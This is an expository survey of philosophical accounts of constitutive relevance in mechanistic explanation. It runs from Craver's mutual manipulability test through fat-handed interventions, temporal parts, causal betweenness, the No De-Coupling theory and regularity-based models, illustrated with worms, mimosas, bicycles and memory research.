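In 2012 Leuridan argued that if Woodward is right about causation, constitutive relevance is a kind of causal relevance that runs between levels in both directions. Most mechanists wanted to avoid this conclusion, but Leuridan accepted it. On his view, diagrams A and B are legitimate and the test works as Craver wrote it.

Baumgartner and Gebharter agree that this is consistent, but the resulting causes are strange. The mimosa's folding would cause the release of potassium, and at the same time the release would cause the folding. Ordinary feedback takes time, as when a rise in body temperature leads to sweating, which later lowers the temperature. Romero adds that the whole would be a redundant cause. If the signals reaching a neuron are sufficient to make it fire, the behaviour of the whole animal has nothing left to contribute. Few mechanists have followed Leuridan,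 though his position shows that the contradiction depends on premise 2 as much as on Craver's test.

### Fat-handed interventions

Another response is to accept diagram C and stop requiring ideal interventions. An intervention is "fat-handed" if it affects its target by more than one route. Chemotherapy, for example, kills healthy cells along with the cancer. A more precise drug might spare the healthy cells, but Romero argues that no amount of precision could separate a mechanism from its parts. On his view, a mechanism's activity and the organised activity of its components are the same physical event, which scientists measure at different resolutions. Nobody could make a tyre roll, for instance, without moving its rubber molecules.

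Romero therefore proposes that if φ is a component in the mechanism for ψ, any intervention on φ is necessarily an intervention on ψ, and vice versa. This removes causation between levels. But it also means that no experiment between levels uses an ideal intervention, so Craver's test needs a weaker notion of intervention, which Romero leaves for others to develop. Fat-handedness is also necessary but not sufficient for relevance, since giving a drug with side effects is a fat-handed intervention too.

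Baumgartner and Gebharter reach a similar position by trying to repair Woodward's theory. In 2011 Woodward revised it so that an intervention on a variable may also change whatever that variable supervenes on. This permits diagram C and makes it possible to satisfy CR2. But under the revised definition of causation, the mimosa's folding again counts as a cause of what happens in its cells. To prevent this, Baumgartner and Gebharter add a condition about time. One variable causes another only if some intervention could change the first and then, strictly later, the second. The folding and its constituents change together, so neither causes the other.

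The amended theory is consistent, but it leaves Craver's test with a different problem. If every top-down intervention changes the whole and the part by separate routes, the intervention alone explains why they change together, and we don't need to suppose that one constitutes the other. Baumgartner and Gebharter compare a model in which the cells constitute the folding with one in which the two only have common causes, and show that both models imply the same correlations.

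Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest looking for something that the common-cause model leaves unexplained. If the folding and the cells were connected only through common causes, researchers who kept looking should eventually find a way to make the leaf fold without affecting those cells. If they never do, the best explanation is that the cells constitute the folding. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore add a fat-handedness criterion to mutual manipulability, which requires every intervention on the phenomenon to change at least one variable in the set of proposed components. Because the criterion covers every possible intervention, experiments can support it but never prove it. They acknowledge that they haven't checked whether scientists reason this way. Baumgartner later developed the idea with Lorenzo Casini into the No De-Coupling theory.

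In *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, Krickel raises several objections to both versions. In one, someone hits a moving car with a huge hammer. The blow stops the car and breaks the windscreen, but the windscreen isn't a component of the car's driving. Baumgartner and Gebharter's criterion applies to a whole set of parts, so it doesn't seem to exclude the windscreen from a set that otherwise contains real components. They could reply that they also require mutual manipulability, and that breaking the windscreen alone would not stop the car.

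Romero's version applies to individual parts, but Krickel thinks it is too strict. Different states of a part can produce the same behaviour in the whole, so some interventions on a genuine component won't change the phenomenon. Romero discusses a related case, the destruction of one neuron in the fusiform gyrus, which presumably would not affect anyone's ability to recognise faces. He answers that a single neuron isn't a component of the face-recognition mechanism, although a large enough group of them is, and that there is no sharp line between the two. This is plausible for one neuron among many thousands, but less convincing for a mechanism with few parts, such as the worm's, where a small change in the firing of a clear component might make no difference.

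Krickel also objects that fat-handedness removes the difference between top-down and bottom-up interventions, since every intervention now acts on both levels at once. Craver relied on that difference to exclude the heartbeat. Both versions also represent the phenomenon with a single variable, which hides what each part contributes. Biologists want to know, for example, which channels matter to the rise of a neuron's electrical pulse and which matter to its fall.

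### Krickel's temporal parts

Krickel's own solution divides the phenomenon into stages. Her example is a mouse in the Morris water maze, a pool of cloudy liquid with a platform hidden below the surface. Once in the water, the mouse swims, turns left and eventually finds the platform. Each of these stages is a temporal part of its navigation, something the whole mouse does for part of the time. The activity of its hippocampus, a brain region that generates spatial maps, is a spatial part. This activity can't cause the whole episode that contains it, but it can cause, and be caused by, stages that don't overlap with it.

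On her definition, a part's activity is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if and only if:

- it is a spatial part of the phenomenon;
- some temporal part of the phenomenon causes it;
- some temporal part of the phenomenon is an effect of it.

If someone had put the mouse into the pool at a different point, its hippocampus would have been active in a different way. If someone had instead changed the activity of the hippocampus, the mouse would have found the platform later, or not at all. The hippocampus therefore counts as a component. The stomach normally doesn't, because changing the mouse's route doesn't affect the stomach's activity, or vice versa.

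This version requires two ordinary causal experiments, not a survey of every possible intervention. But Krickel gives up the idea that anyone manipulates the phenomenon as a whole. Manipulability becomes a causal relation between a component and a stage of the phenomenon, and only relevance remains non-causal. Components active at the very start or end of the phenomenon have no earlier or later stage to interact with, so she divides the first or last stage further until some part of it comes before or after the component's activity.

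The definition also applies to particular episodes, not to kinds of behaviour. Scientists can't go back and change what one mouse's hippocampus did, so they have to compare similar trials and then similar animals. Krickel imagines a mouse whose weak stomach growls whenever the mouse swims fast, and the growling disturbs its movements. By her definition, the growling is constitutively relevant to that mouse's movements. She explains why it isn't relevant in mice in general, but some readers may find it odd that it counts as relevant even once. They might say that the growling interferes with the mechanism instead of belonging to it, and her definition can't distinguish the two.

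### Harinen's three variables

Harinen also divides the phenomenon, but into an input and an output. Many phenomena are regular connections between the two, such as a touch followed by a reversal. Craver's book had already explained that we intervene on a system's behaviour by creating the conditions in which it normally occurs. Harinen concludes that the test involves three variables: the input ψ_in, the component's activity φ and the output ψ_out.

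In the bicycle brake example, ψ_in is the force on the lever, φ is the movement of the cable and ψ_out is the pressure of the pads on the rim. In a top-down experiment, someone squeezes the lever and watches the cable. In a bottom-up experiment, someone pulls the cable and watches the pads, perhaps while also squeezing the lever. Neither experiment requires the braking as a whole to cause the movement of the cable. The cable is causally between the lever and the pads, and Harinen calls his view "causal inbetweenness".

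The input may consist of many small events. When a neuron receives a signal, for instance, molecules bind to about a thousand receptors on its surface. An intervention on the signal must also change the receptors, so Harinen relies on Woodward's revised rule, which permits this. If a voltage-sensitive channel further along the neuron then opens, the signal counts as a cause of its opening.

Harinen places the signal at a higher level than the channel, and so accepts causation between levels, downwards from the input and upwards to the output. This concedes less than Leuridan does, because the causes come before their effects and don't overlap with them, but it still conflicts with the usual view of mechanisms. Prychitko (2019), in *The Causal Situationist Account of Constitutive Relevance*, lists three claims from Craver's book that an account should be consistent with: experiments between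 levels establish relevance, those experiments are interventions, and a mechanism and its components don't cause each other. Prychitko says no account then available was consistent with all three. Krickel worries that Harinen's reading makes a component just a link in the chain from input to output, so that constitutive explanation seems to become a special kind of etiological explanation.

Craver and colleagues adopted the three-variable reading in 2021, when they replaced mutual manipulability with matched interlevel experiments, but they disagree with Harinen about levels. In their view, the touch and the crawling mark where the worm's response begins and ends, so they are at neither a higher nor a lower level than the mechanism between them. A touch that makes ALML fire is therefore an ordinary cause of the firing.

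## Constitutive relevance as lying causally between input and output

A biologist can stroke a worm's head and record from ALML. The mutual manipulability account had problems because it described this as an ideal intervention on the worm's whole response with respect to one of its own parts. In their 2021 paper, Craver and colleagues instead describe the same experiment as an intervention on the beginning of the response, with ALML firing a moment later. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* had sketched this idea informally, but the 2021 paper develops it into a new test and a new theory of what relevance is.

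### Redrawing the phenomenon

Craver's 2007 book pictured a mechanism as a large oval, for the whole system S doing ψ, above a group of smaller ovals for its parts and their activities. Craver and colleagues now find this picture misleading because the large oval's crisp outline suggests that every mechanism belongs to one well-defined thing. But transmission across a synapse takes two cells, and no single thing erodes a riverbank or scatters the light that makes the sky blue. The picture also fails to distinguish spatial parts, such as ALML in the worm, from temporal parts, such as ALML's firing, which is a stage in a process.

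Their new picture is a line from an input, ψ_in, to an output, ψ_out, with the activities of the components in between. A simplified version for the worm would be:

touch (ψ_in) → ALML fires → AVD becomes active → motor neurons fire → backward crawling (ψ_out)

The response ψ is the whole process from input to output. Few real mechanisms are a simple chain, and Craver and colleagues suggest imagining a rope of entwined fibres instead. A process can branch, rejoin and contain backups, and the same component can act several times, as the lungs do in breathing. Feedback also fits this account if each round comes later than the one before.

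Baumgartner and Gebharter considered three ways to diagram an intervention on a phenomenon and rejected them all. Craver and colleagues add a fourth, *I* → ψ_in → … → φ → … → ψ_out. The intervention (*I*) changes the input (ψ_in), the input changes the part's activity (φ), and that activity changes the output (ψ_out). No two items in the diagram overlap, so no whole has to cause its own part.

### Matched interlevel experiments

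The new test is called matched interlevel experiments. Four conditions are together enough to establish that X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to ψ:

- (CR1i) If an experimenter brings about ψ_in while preventing or inhibiting φ, then ψ_out changes or fails to occur.
- (CR1e) If an experimenter stimulates φ, then ψ_out occurs.
- (CR2*) If an experimenter brings about ψ_in and ψ_out occurs, then φ occurs too.
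- (Matching) The φ in the bottom-up experiments (CR1i and CR1e) is the same kind of activity as the φ in the top-down experiment (CR2*), and its values fall in overlapping ranges.

Let φ be the firing of the worm's front touch neurons. CR1i requires that silencing these neurons stops the worm from reversing when it is stroked near the head, or changes how it reverses. CR1e requires that exciting them makes an untouched worm reverse, which happened when researchers activated them with light. CR2* requires that the neurons fire when a stroke makes the worm reverse.

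People often call recordings of this last kind "correlational" because they show only that a neuron fires while the animal moves. Craver and colleagues consider this a half-truth. The experimenter produced the touch, so the recording can show that the touch drives the firing if it is compared with a control recording made without the touch. Without that comparison, a neuron that fired all the time could be mistaken for one that responds to touch.

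Craver and colleagues drop Craver's earlier requirement that X be a part of S. They reason that the requirement adds nothing if "S" is just a name for all the things that take part in ψ.

### Why the activities have to match

Suppose one laboratory finds that stroking the worm makes a certain neuron fire in oscillating bursts, and another finds that the worm turns when an electrode drives the same neuron at a steady 80 spikes per second. Nobody has shown that the bursts make the worm turn. If both laboratories report that the neuron was "activated", this filler term hides the gap, because it covers both firing patterns and so makes the results seem to fit together.

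A mismatch can also be a matter of degree. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes ALML fire faster. Stimulating ALML far too strongly can raise its firing rate enough to kill the cell, an effect known as excitotoxicity. But brushing the worm can't kill ALML, because the firing rates that touch produces don't overlap with the rates that kill.

Craver and colleagues admit that Matching is vague, since they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind or when their values overlap enough. Even so, Matching is a demanding requirement for experimenters. A researcher who excites the touch neurons with light would need to show that the light makes them fire roughly as a touch does.

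### What the experiments are evidence for

Craver and colleagues think much of the earlier confusion arose because people failed to separate questions about evidence from questions about what makes a claim true. The four conditions concern evidence. Craver and colleagues' metaphysical claim is that constitutive relevance *is* causal betweenness. On this view, the firing of ALML is relevant to the worm's response because it lies causally between the touch and the crawling.

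The philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to define betweenness by probabilities in 1956. Roughly, B is between A and C if C is more probable given B than given A, and if A makes no further difference to the probability of C once B has occurred:

P(C | B) > P(C | A) and P(C | A and B) = P(C | B)

Salmon objected that some causal chains reach their outcome by an unlikely route. A football may bounce off the referee's head into the goal. Hitting the referee made a goal less likely, but it still came between the kick and the goal. Craver and colleagues therefore require a productive process, in which A helps produce B and B helps produce C. They leave open what production is, but acknowledge that it must cover mechanisms that work by inhibition, where the cause acts by stopping something.

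They also link betweenness to causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug might prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure, in which case blood pressure mediates some of the drug's effect. Similarly, a touch affects the worm's movement "partly or wholly" through the touch neurons. Craver and colleagues cite work by the computer scientist Judea Pearl that extends the idea from on/off variables to variables with many values.

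Craver and colleagues' theory so far covers only particular events, such as one worm's response on one occasion. Experiments compare many occasions and usually many worms, so the theory doesn't yet fully apply to the evidence. Craver and colleagues list extending it to kinds of event as future work.

### Why failing the test proves nothing

Craver and colleagues use the kidney and the bottom bracket to show that the new test is also sufficient but not necessary for relevance. Removing one kidney has no visible effect unless the system is under real strain, so a working kidney can fail CR1i.

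The bottom bracket fails CR1e because stimulating it can't drive the bicycle, although turning the spindle inside it directly can. Craver and colleagues think every known mechanism depends on stable structures like this. Touching a worm doesn't create ALML or alter the structure of its neurotransmitters, but the worm's response depends on both.

Researchers may also have other evidence, such as that one event comes too late to contribute to another, or that two neurons have no synapse between them. Aizawa, in *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies*, goes further and argues that important discoveries about components involved no experiments between levels. In one of their 1952 experiments, Hodgkin and Huxley held the voltage across an axon's membrane at a chosen value, first in a solution containing sodium, then in one without it, then in the original kind again. The early current flowed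 inward when the solution contained sodium and outward when it didn't. They concluded that sodium ions were crossing the membrane, although they could not measure the ions' movement directly. They relied on what they knew about sodium's charge and its concentration on each side, and on how well the hypothesis explained the currents.

Craver and colleagues can accept this example, because they never claimed that their test was the only way to identify a component. But Aizawa also asks why philosophers of science should care about sufficient conditions that scientists don't use. Biologists do use some of these conditions, for instance when they destroy the worm's touch neurons and when they artificially excite them. The test seems to describe one common way of finding components, rather than how science finds them in general.

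### Has constitution become causation?

Philosophers of medicine and biology soon took up the 2021 account, as did people debating whether the mind extends beyond the body. One of them, Smart, argued in 2022 that a wearable holographic device is a component of the process by which its user predicts the structure of proteins. In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) think this enthusiasm is misplaced. They take the main aims of Craver's 2007 book to be showing that constitution differs from causation and separating a phenomenon's constituents from everything else, and they argue that the new account achieves neither.

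In mutual manipulability, the part and the whole depended on each other. In the new account, the firing depends on the touch and the crawling depends on the firing, and both dependences are causal. Baumgartner and Casini add that nobody manipulates the phenomenon any more. Stroking the worm changes the input. Changing the phenomenon, which they take to be the way outputs depend on inputs, would require something like rewiring the worm's nervous system. Finding constituents becomes a matter of finding the causal structure between two variables, and researchers already have methods for that. Constitutive explanation would then be a kind of causal explanation.

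Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, accepts this diagnosis. On Şerban's view, the new account escapes the charge of incoherence by reducing constitution to causal mediation, and experiments on the action potential that meet its conditions establish only mediation. Şerban holds that mechanistic explanations lose little as a result, because their power comes from skilful investigation of complex causal structures at many scales.

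A defender could also concede less. The firing of ALML is a cause of the crawling and an effect of the touch, but it is also part of the response that runs from one to the other. Causal position determines which parts are relevant, but the firing is still related to the whole response as part to whole. This reply works if the phenomenon is a process, but not if it is the dependence of crawling on touch, as Baumgartner and Casini assume, because a neuron's firing isn't part of a dependence. Craver and colleagues encourage both readings. They write that ψ-ing "just is" the organised activities of the components, but also describe a higher level consisting of "input-output relations". They need the process reading to distinguish constitutive from etiological explanation.

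### A test that never excludes anything

In his 2007 book, Craver used mutual manipulability to show that the extra blood flow in active brain regions isn't a component of the mechanism for a mental task, since preventing the increase doesn't stop someone from performing the task. The new test can't support that conclusion, because if the blood flow fails CR1i, it may still be a component that the test has missed, like the kidney. Baumgartner and Casini object that Craver wanted to judge explanations by whether they include all and only the relevant components, and a test that never excludes anything can't show that an explanation includes too much. They also point out that the test can't settle disputes about extended minds fairly, since it might show that a holographic device is part of someone's thinking but could never show that it isn't.

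This objection to the test is correct, but it is weaker against the claim that relevance is betweenness, because that claim makes anything that doesn't lie between the input and the output irrelevant by definition. For example, if no influence passes through the touch neuron PVM to the worm's escape, PVM is not a component of the escape mechanism, and researchers can look for evidence of that. But they need to know exactly what "between" means, and Baumgartner and Casini find three incompatible meanings in the 2021 paper.

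### Paths and processes

On the *path* reading, φ lies between ψ_in and ψ_out if some change in the input makes a difference to φ and some change in φ makes a difference to the output. Baumgartner and Casini agree that the test establishes this much, but the test requires more than this reading needs. CR2* shows that the input affects φ, and either CR1i or CR1e shows that φ affects the output, so two experiments would be enough and matching would have no purpose. Craver and colleagues' example of the dying neuron suggests that they can't mean the path reading. Touch affects ALML's firing rate and the firing rate can affect whether ALML dies, so on this reading the firing would lie between a gentle touch and a death that no gentle touch can cause.

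The *process* reading is stricter. It requires the same value of φ to be both an effect of the input and a cause of the output, in the same background conditions. Baumgartner and Casini illustrate the difference with finasteride, a drug that lowers testosterone. Suppose hair grows only when testosterone falls below some threshold, and finasteride can't lower it that far. A path runs from the drug through testosterone to hair growth, but the drug never makes hair grow. In their terms, the path has no "active causal route". Matching seems intended to guarantee an active route, but they argue that it fails to.

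Their counterexample is a system with two paths from input to output, one through φ and another through a second intermediate, ω. Each variable is either on or off. The system can be in any of three contexts, which stand for different background conditions, and it obeys these rules:

- ω is on exactly when ψ_in is on.
- φ is on in context 1 whatever the input, and in context 3 if ψ_in is on. Otherwise it is off.
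- ψ_out is on in context 1 if both ω and φ are on, in context 2 if φ is on, and in context 3 if ω is on. Otherwise it is off.

If nobody interferes with φ or ω, the variables take these values:

| Context | ψ_in | ω | φ | ψ_out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | on | off |
| 1 | on | on | on | on |
| 2 | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | on | on | off | off |
| 3 | off | off | off | off |
| 3 | on | on | on | on |

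Suppose three researchers test φ, each in a different context. In context 1, the first switches the input on and forces φ off. The output turns off because it needs both intermediates in this context, so φ passes CR1i. In context 2, the second forces φ on and the output comes on, which satisfies CR1e. In context 3, the third switches the input on and finds both φ and the output on, as CR2* requires. Matching also holds, because "on" is the same value of φ throughout. According to the test, φ is therefore a constituent.

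Yet the input never affects the output through φ. In context 1, φ is on whether or not there is any input, and in context 2 it is off either way. In context 3, φ responds to the input, but the output depends only on ω.

Baumgartner and Casini recommend a test of Woodward's that keeps the background stable and blocks the path not being tested. In context 3, if a researcher held ω off and switched the input on, φ would come on but the output would stay off, so the input doesn't affect the output through φ. If the researcher held φ off instead, switching the input on would still turn the output on through ω. In contexts 1 and 2, φ doesn't respond to the input. On the process reading, therefore, only ω is a constituent.

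The counterexample refutes the 2021 test as Craver and colleagues wrote it, but a small repair is available. Mutual manipulability concerned changes "in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation", a phrase the 2021 test omits. If all three experiments must take place in the same context, φ fails the test in every context. In context 1, φ is already on without any input, and stimulating it doesn't produce the output. In context 2, the input never produces the output, so there is no phenomenon to investigate. In context 3, forcing φ on or off makes no difference to the output.

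The repair makes the test harder to carry out. A worm's response depends on what it is already doing, so the context can change from one moment to the next. If one laboratory records from worms glued in place and another watches worms crawl freely, it may be a mistake to combine their results.

### The bottom bracket again

The bottom bracket fits neither reading. Pedalling has no effect on it, so it isn't on any causal path from pedalling to moving, and no process runs through it. Craver and colleagues still insist that it is a component, so Baumgartner and Casini consider a *modulation* reading, on which φ counts as "between" if it lies on the path or affects how the path works.

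Baumgartner and Casini object that the bracket isn't causally between the pedalling and the bicycle's movement. A burning match starts a forest fire only if there is oxygen, but the match doesn't cause the oxygen to be there. The match and the oxygen are separate causes of the fire, just as the bracket and the pedalling are separate causes of the bicycle's movement. Craver and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the bracket is part of an event between the pedalling and the movement, the turning of the spindle. For Baumgartner and Casini, this places the bracket between the two in time but not causally. The weight of the frame is involved in the same events, and pedalling doesn't cause that either.

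If the theory counted standing conditions of the process as components, along with whatever lies causally between input and output, then gravity, moderate temperatures and the friction of the road would be components of cycling, and almost every mechanism would have countless components. The obvious fix is to count only standing conditions that are parts of the bicycle, which would keep the bracket and exclude gravity. Baumgartner and Casini say that Craver and colleagues can't do this, because they dropped both the parthood requirement and the whole system S, which they considered a source of the original problem.

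This last objection seems too strong. The original problem was the requirement to intervene on the whole with respect to its parts. A theory can mention the bicycle to specify where its components must be without requiring an intervention on the bicycle as a whole. But parthood alone would still count too many things as relevant, including the heartbeat in Craver's example of word completion.

A defender may do better to concede that the bracket is not a component. On the process reading, it is a condition that lets the mechanism work, and an explanation can mention it as such. Craver and colleagues seem reluctant to concede this. They suggest that there may be more than one way to lie causally between an input and an output, but haven't said what the other way would be.

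### What happens to levels

Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, raises a different problem. If the worm's response is simply the chain of activities between touch and crawling, then ALML's firing is simply a chain of smaller activities, such as channels opening and ions moving, and each of those may be a chain too. Replacing every link with its own chain eventually leaves a single long chain of fundamental activities, and "the firing of ALML" is only a label for one stretch of it. Kistler calls this "mechanistic nihilism", because neurons firing and worms reversing would no longer be real activities with effects of their own. There may also be no bottom level, and some philosophers doubt that fundamental physics includes causes. But biologists manipulate and measure neurons and whole worms, which Kistler takes as a strong reason to think that both are real.

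Even if the response is a chain of activities, it doesn't follow that "the response" is only a name. A wall may be nothing more than bricks in a certain arrangement and still keep the wind out. Aizawa notes that Craver and colleagues could point to their own discussion of levels, although he thinks the charge still has force if their test is meant to describe scientific practice. Kistler has a stronger case in suggesting that betweenness doesn't determine how to divide the chain. Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons lie between a neuron's input and output just as its channels do, so the new account gives no reason to prefer the channels.

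Kistler proposes keeping the three experiments but requiring each intervention and measurement to be specific to a level. For example, a researcher touches the whole worm, records from a single neuron a few milliseconds later, and then watches the whole worm move. Each experiment reveals only causes and effects, though these can be at different levels. The researcher builds a separate causal model for each candidate component and then combines them. An activity then counts as a constituent if it takes place inside the worm, falls between the input and the output in time, and has passed all three experiments.

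This restores the part-whole relation that Baumgartner and Casini found missing, though Kistler presents it as a sketch that needs more work. One difficulty is how to assign an intervention to a level. Kistler says that touching the worm's head with a hair belongs to the level of the whole worm because the hair is about as big as the head. But size doesn't determine mechanistic level. In the local sense of "level" that most new mechanists use, the hair has no level relative to the worm's neurons, because it isn't a component of anything in the worm.

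## Accounts that keep constitution separate from causation

If constitutive relevance is only a causal position between an input and an output, constitutive explanation becomes a kind of causal explanation. Some philosophers have tried to define constitution in ways that avoid this. Mutual manipulability failed because nobody can change a phenomenon as a whole without also changing some of its parts. In *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017), Baumgartner and Casini propose that this inseparability sets constituents apart, and call their account the No De-Coupling theory.

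### Inferring constitution from failure

A touch that makes a mimosa fold its leaf must affect the folding and the cells at the leaf's base by separate routes. Baumgartner and Casini call the touch a "common cause" of both. Woodward objects that we should be able to change the effects of a common cause separately, which we can't do here. Baumgartner and Casini reply that the term "two-path cause" would do just as well, since their argument needs only the two routes.

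People can usually break the correlations that common causes produce. Hot weather raises sales of both ice cream and sun cream, but a shop can sell more ice cream alone by cutting its price. Baumgartner and Gebharter had already proposed looking for correlations that nobody can break. If every attempt to fold the leaf without affecting the cells fails, a model in which the cells constitute the folding explains the failure, but a model containing only common causes does not. Baumgartner and Casini therefore treat the discovery of constitution as an inference to the best explanation (abduction).

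It only has to be impossible to change the leaf's folding without also changing the cells. The cells might lose slightly more potassium without changing how the leaf folds, so finding a way to change the cells alone would prove nothing.

The strength of this inference depends on what else could explain the failure. Romero thinks that a mechanism's activity and the organised activity of its components are the same event, which would explain equally well why nobody can separate them. Baumgartner and Casini assume, like most mechanists, that the two are not identical, so their experiments can't favour constitution over identity.

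### The definition at work

In the 2025 version of the theory, a part's activity Φ₁ is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon Ψ if and only if there is a set of variables *V* that contains Ψ and a smaller set **Φ**, with Φ₁ among its members, such that:

- (Parthood) Whatever the members of **Φ** do together is part, in space and time, of an instance of Ψ.
- (Coupling) Any variable in *V* that causes Ψ also causes some member of **Φ**, by a separate route.
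- (Minimality) Removing any member of **Φ** would make Coupling fail for the rest.
- (No De-Coupling) Coupling still holds however many variables researchers add to *V*.

Baumgartner and Casini's example is a cruising car. The engine is a constituent of the cruise, while the air conditioning, which the engine drives, is a mere correlate. To see how the conditions separate them, let Ψ be the car's cruising under its own power, and suppose someone tries four things:

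| Action | Cruise under own power | Engine | Wheels | Air conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the engine | Stops | Stops | Slow down | Stops |
| Shift into neutral | Stops | Keeps running | Slow down | Keeps running |
| Switch off the engine while a truck tows the car at the same speed | Stops | Stops | Keep turning | Stops |
| Do the same, with the truck also powering the air conditioning | Stops | Stops | Keep turning | Keeps running |

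After the first three actions, two pairs satisfy both Coupling and Minimality: the engine with the wheels, and the air conditioning with the wheels. Whenever the cruise stopped, at least one member of each pair changed, and no single part changed every time. The fourth action stops the cruise while the air conditioning and wheels carry on, which shows that this pair was coupled to the cruise only by accident. The engine and wheels remain coupled to it. Adding the air conditioning to them would violate Minimality, so the air conditioning isn't a constituent. Further tests would add other parts, such as the gears.

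The example works only because the phenomenon is cruising *under its own power*. If it were simply the car's movement, the engine could affect it only through the wheels. The wheels alone would then satisfy Coupling, and Minimality would exclude the engine. The same problem can arise for any mechanism whose parts act in a chain. For instance, ALML affects the worm's crawling only through the motor neurons. A defender can avoid this by choosing the phenomenon and the variables carefully, but the definition gives no guidance on how to choose them.

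On this theory, both kidneys are constituents of the regulation of the blood's concentration, though perhaps in different minimal sets. The bicycle's bottom bracket is not a constituent of its movement because, according to Baumgartner and Casini, the two vary independently and so share no causes. This is hard to reconcile with their own remark that the bracket influences the movement, and with the fact that removing the bracket would change both.

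No single experiment can establish constitution. In an ideal experiment on causation, researchers change one variable, hold everything else fixed and see whether another variable changes, but nobody can isolate a phenomenon from its constituents in that way. Successfully separating the phenomenon from a proposed set of constituents refutes that set, but any member might still belong to a different set of constituents. Conclusions that a part is or isn't a constituent therefore remain provisional.

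### Memory and long-term potentiation

Baumgartner and Casini left open whether scientists reason in this way. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, argue that the No De-Coupling theory describes research on long-term potentiation (LTP) better than mutual manipulability does. LTP is a lasting increase in the strength of signalling between neurons after rapid stimulation, and many neuroscientists have suspected that it is how brains store memories.

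Researchers had recorded strengthened responses in the brains of animals that were learning. In 1986 Morris and colleagues reported that AP5, a drug that blocks LTP, also seemed to impair rats' learning in a water maze. If one successful experiment in each direction were enough, these results might have settled the question early.

Researchers kept testing the connection between long-term potentiation (LTP) and spatial learning, and some of their results counted against it. In 1995 Bannerman and colleagues trained rats on a spatial task, then gave them AP5, a drug that blocks LTP, and trained them in another room. The rats still learned. Saucier and Cain found that non-spatial practice in the maze was also enough to protect rats from the drug's effect. The drug may have impaired the rats' movements, and practice may have helped them cope. Other experimenters stimulated the hippocampus until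 its synapses supposedly could not strengthen further. Castro and colleagues reported in 1989 that such animals couldn't learn a spatial task normally, but Jeffery and Morris reported in 1993 that animals with more LTP learned better.

Şerban and Holm read these experiments as attempts to break the coupling between LTP and learning, and they attribute the growing scepticism about LTP to the experiments that seemed to succeed. Blocking LTP with the drug AP5 is not enough to break the coupling, since a part can change while the whole stays the same. The important result is that the rats still learned from training while the drug was blocking LTP. Even this would count only against the kind of LTP that AP5 blocks.

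The case doesn't clearly favour one theory over the other. Craver's test requires ideal interventions, and the drugs in these studies have side effects. Alcohol, for example, inhibits LTP but also disrupts the brain in other ways. A defender of mutual manipulability could say that neuroscientists kept investigating because they doubted they had met its conditions. Şerban and Holm also acknowledge that surprisingly few experiments manipulate behaviour and look for changes in LTP, although these would be the most informative for testing the theory. They take no position on whether constitution and causation are different relations in the world, so they defend the theory only as an account of method.

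### Constituents as parts of sufficient conditions

Couch, in *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance* (2011), objects that mutual manipulability describes how researchers find out that a part is relevant, not what its relevance consists in. Couch instead defines a relevant part using J. L. Mackie's idea of an "inus" condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. For example, the light-sensitive pigment in the eye can't distinguish colours by itself, because light has to reach it. But it belongs to a set of conditions that are together sufficient for the eye's share of the task, and the set would not be sufficient without it. Waste floating through the eye is irrelevant because such a set is sufficient without it.

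Jens Harbecke had proposed a similar regularity theory in *Mechanistic Constitution in Neurobiological Explanations* (2010), with spatial memory in rats as the main example. A condition is minimally sufficient if it guarantees the phenomenon but would stop doing so if any one of its parts were removed. Harbecke joins such conditions with "or" and drops any that the others make superfluous. The remaining factors are the candidate constituents.

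Consider an aircraft that can fly level on either of its two engines. Let *L* and *R* mean that the left and right engines are running, *W* that the wings are intact, *C* that the cabin lights are on, and *P* that the aircraft flies level. When *L*, *R*, *W* and *C* all hold, it flies. Crossing *R* and *C* off the list leaves a condition that still guarantees flight, but crossing off *L* or *W* as well does not. So "*L* and *W*" is minimally sufficient, and by the same reasoning so is "*R* and *W*". With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ↔ for "exactly when", the result is:

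*P* ↔ (*L* ∧ *W*) ∨ (*R* ∧ *W*)

Neither engine is superfluous, because the aircraft sometimes flies on only one. Both engines therefore count as constituents, even though shutting down either one would not end the flight.

The cabin lights are harder to exclude. If they are on exactly when at least one engine is running, then *P* ↔ *C* ∧ *W* fits the data equally well with the lights in place of the engines. To rule out this formula, someone has to switch off the lights while the aircraft flies on the left engine alone, and again while it flies on the right alone. Only the formula with both engines then covers every flight.

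The wings, like the bottom bracket, are a standing condition. On this account they are constituents because the engines can't keep the aircraft up without them. But by the same reasoning, the energy supply of the worm's cells would be a constituent of the worm's reversal.

Excluding correlates requires data on many combinations of factors. Harbecke's procedure relies on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares situations that are alike except in one respect. *Constitutive inference and the problem of a complete variation of factors* (2018) acknowledges that the complete variation this requires is often impossible in constitutive cases, because nobody can remove the phenomenon while keeping all its constituents in place. In 2019 Harbecke adjusted the theory to use sets of factors that can occur independently of one another. Baumgartner and Casini raise the more basic objection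 that even in a perfectly controlled comparison, an intervention that changes both part and phenomenon may have reached each of them separately, so the result can't prove constitution.

### From data tables to models

*Uncovering Constitutive-Mechanistic Models in the Cognitive and Biological Sciences* (Mierau, Harbecke and Schmidt 2024) presents mLCA, a computer program that implements the regularity theory. It takes a table of on/off data and returns the multi-level models that fit. The user must first assign each factor to a level. If all the factors in a formula are at one level, the program treats the formula as causal. If those on the left share a level and the one on the right is one level higher, it treats the formula as a possible case of constitution. It discards all other formulas. Without the assigned levels, the program couldn't distinguish causes from constituents, because both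 appear in the data as regularities.

Even then, more than one model usually fits the data. In one example, *H* occurs exactly when *D* and *E* both do, and *I* exactly when *F* and *G* both do. Another factor at the same level, *J*, occurs exactly when *D*, *E*, *F* and *G* all do. The four might cause *J* directly, or they might cause *H* and *I*, which then cause *J*. Two mixtures of these models also fit. The number of models grows quickly as researchers add factors and levels. Mierau and colleagues conclude that choosing among them requires pragmatic judgement, for instance about which levels help people understand the system. They add that researchers may never know for certain which model is true.

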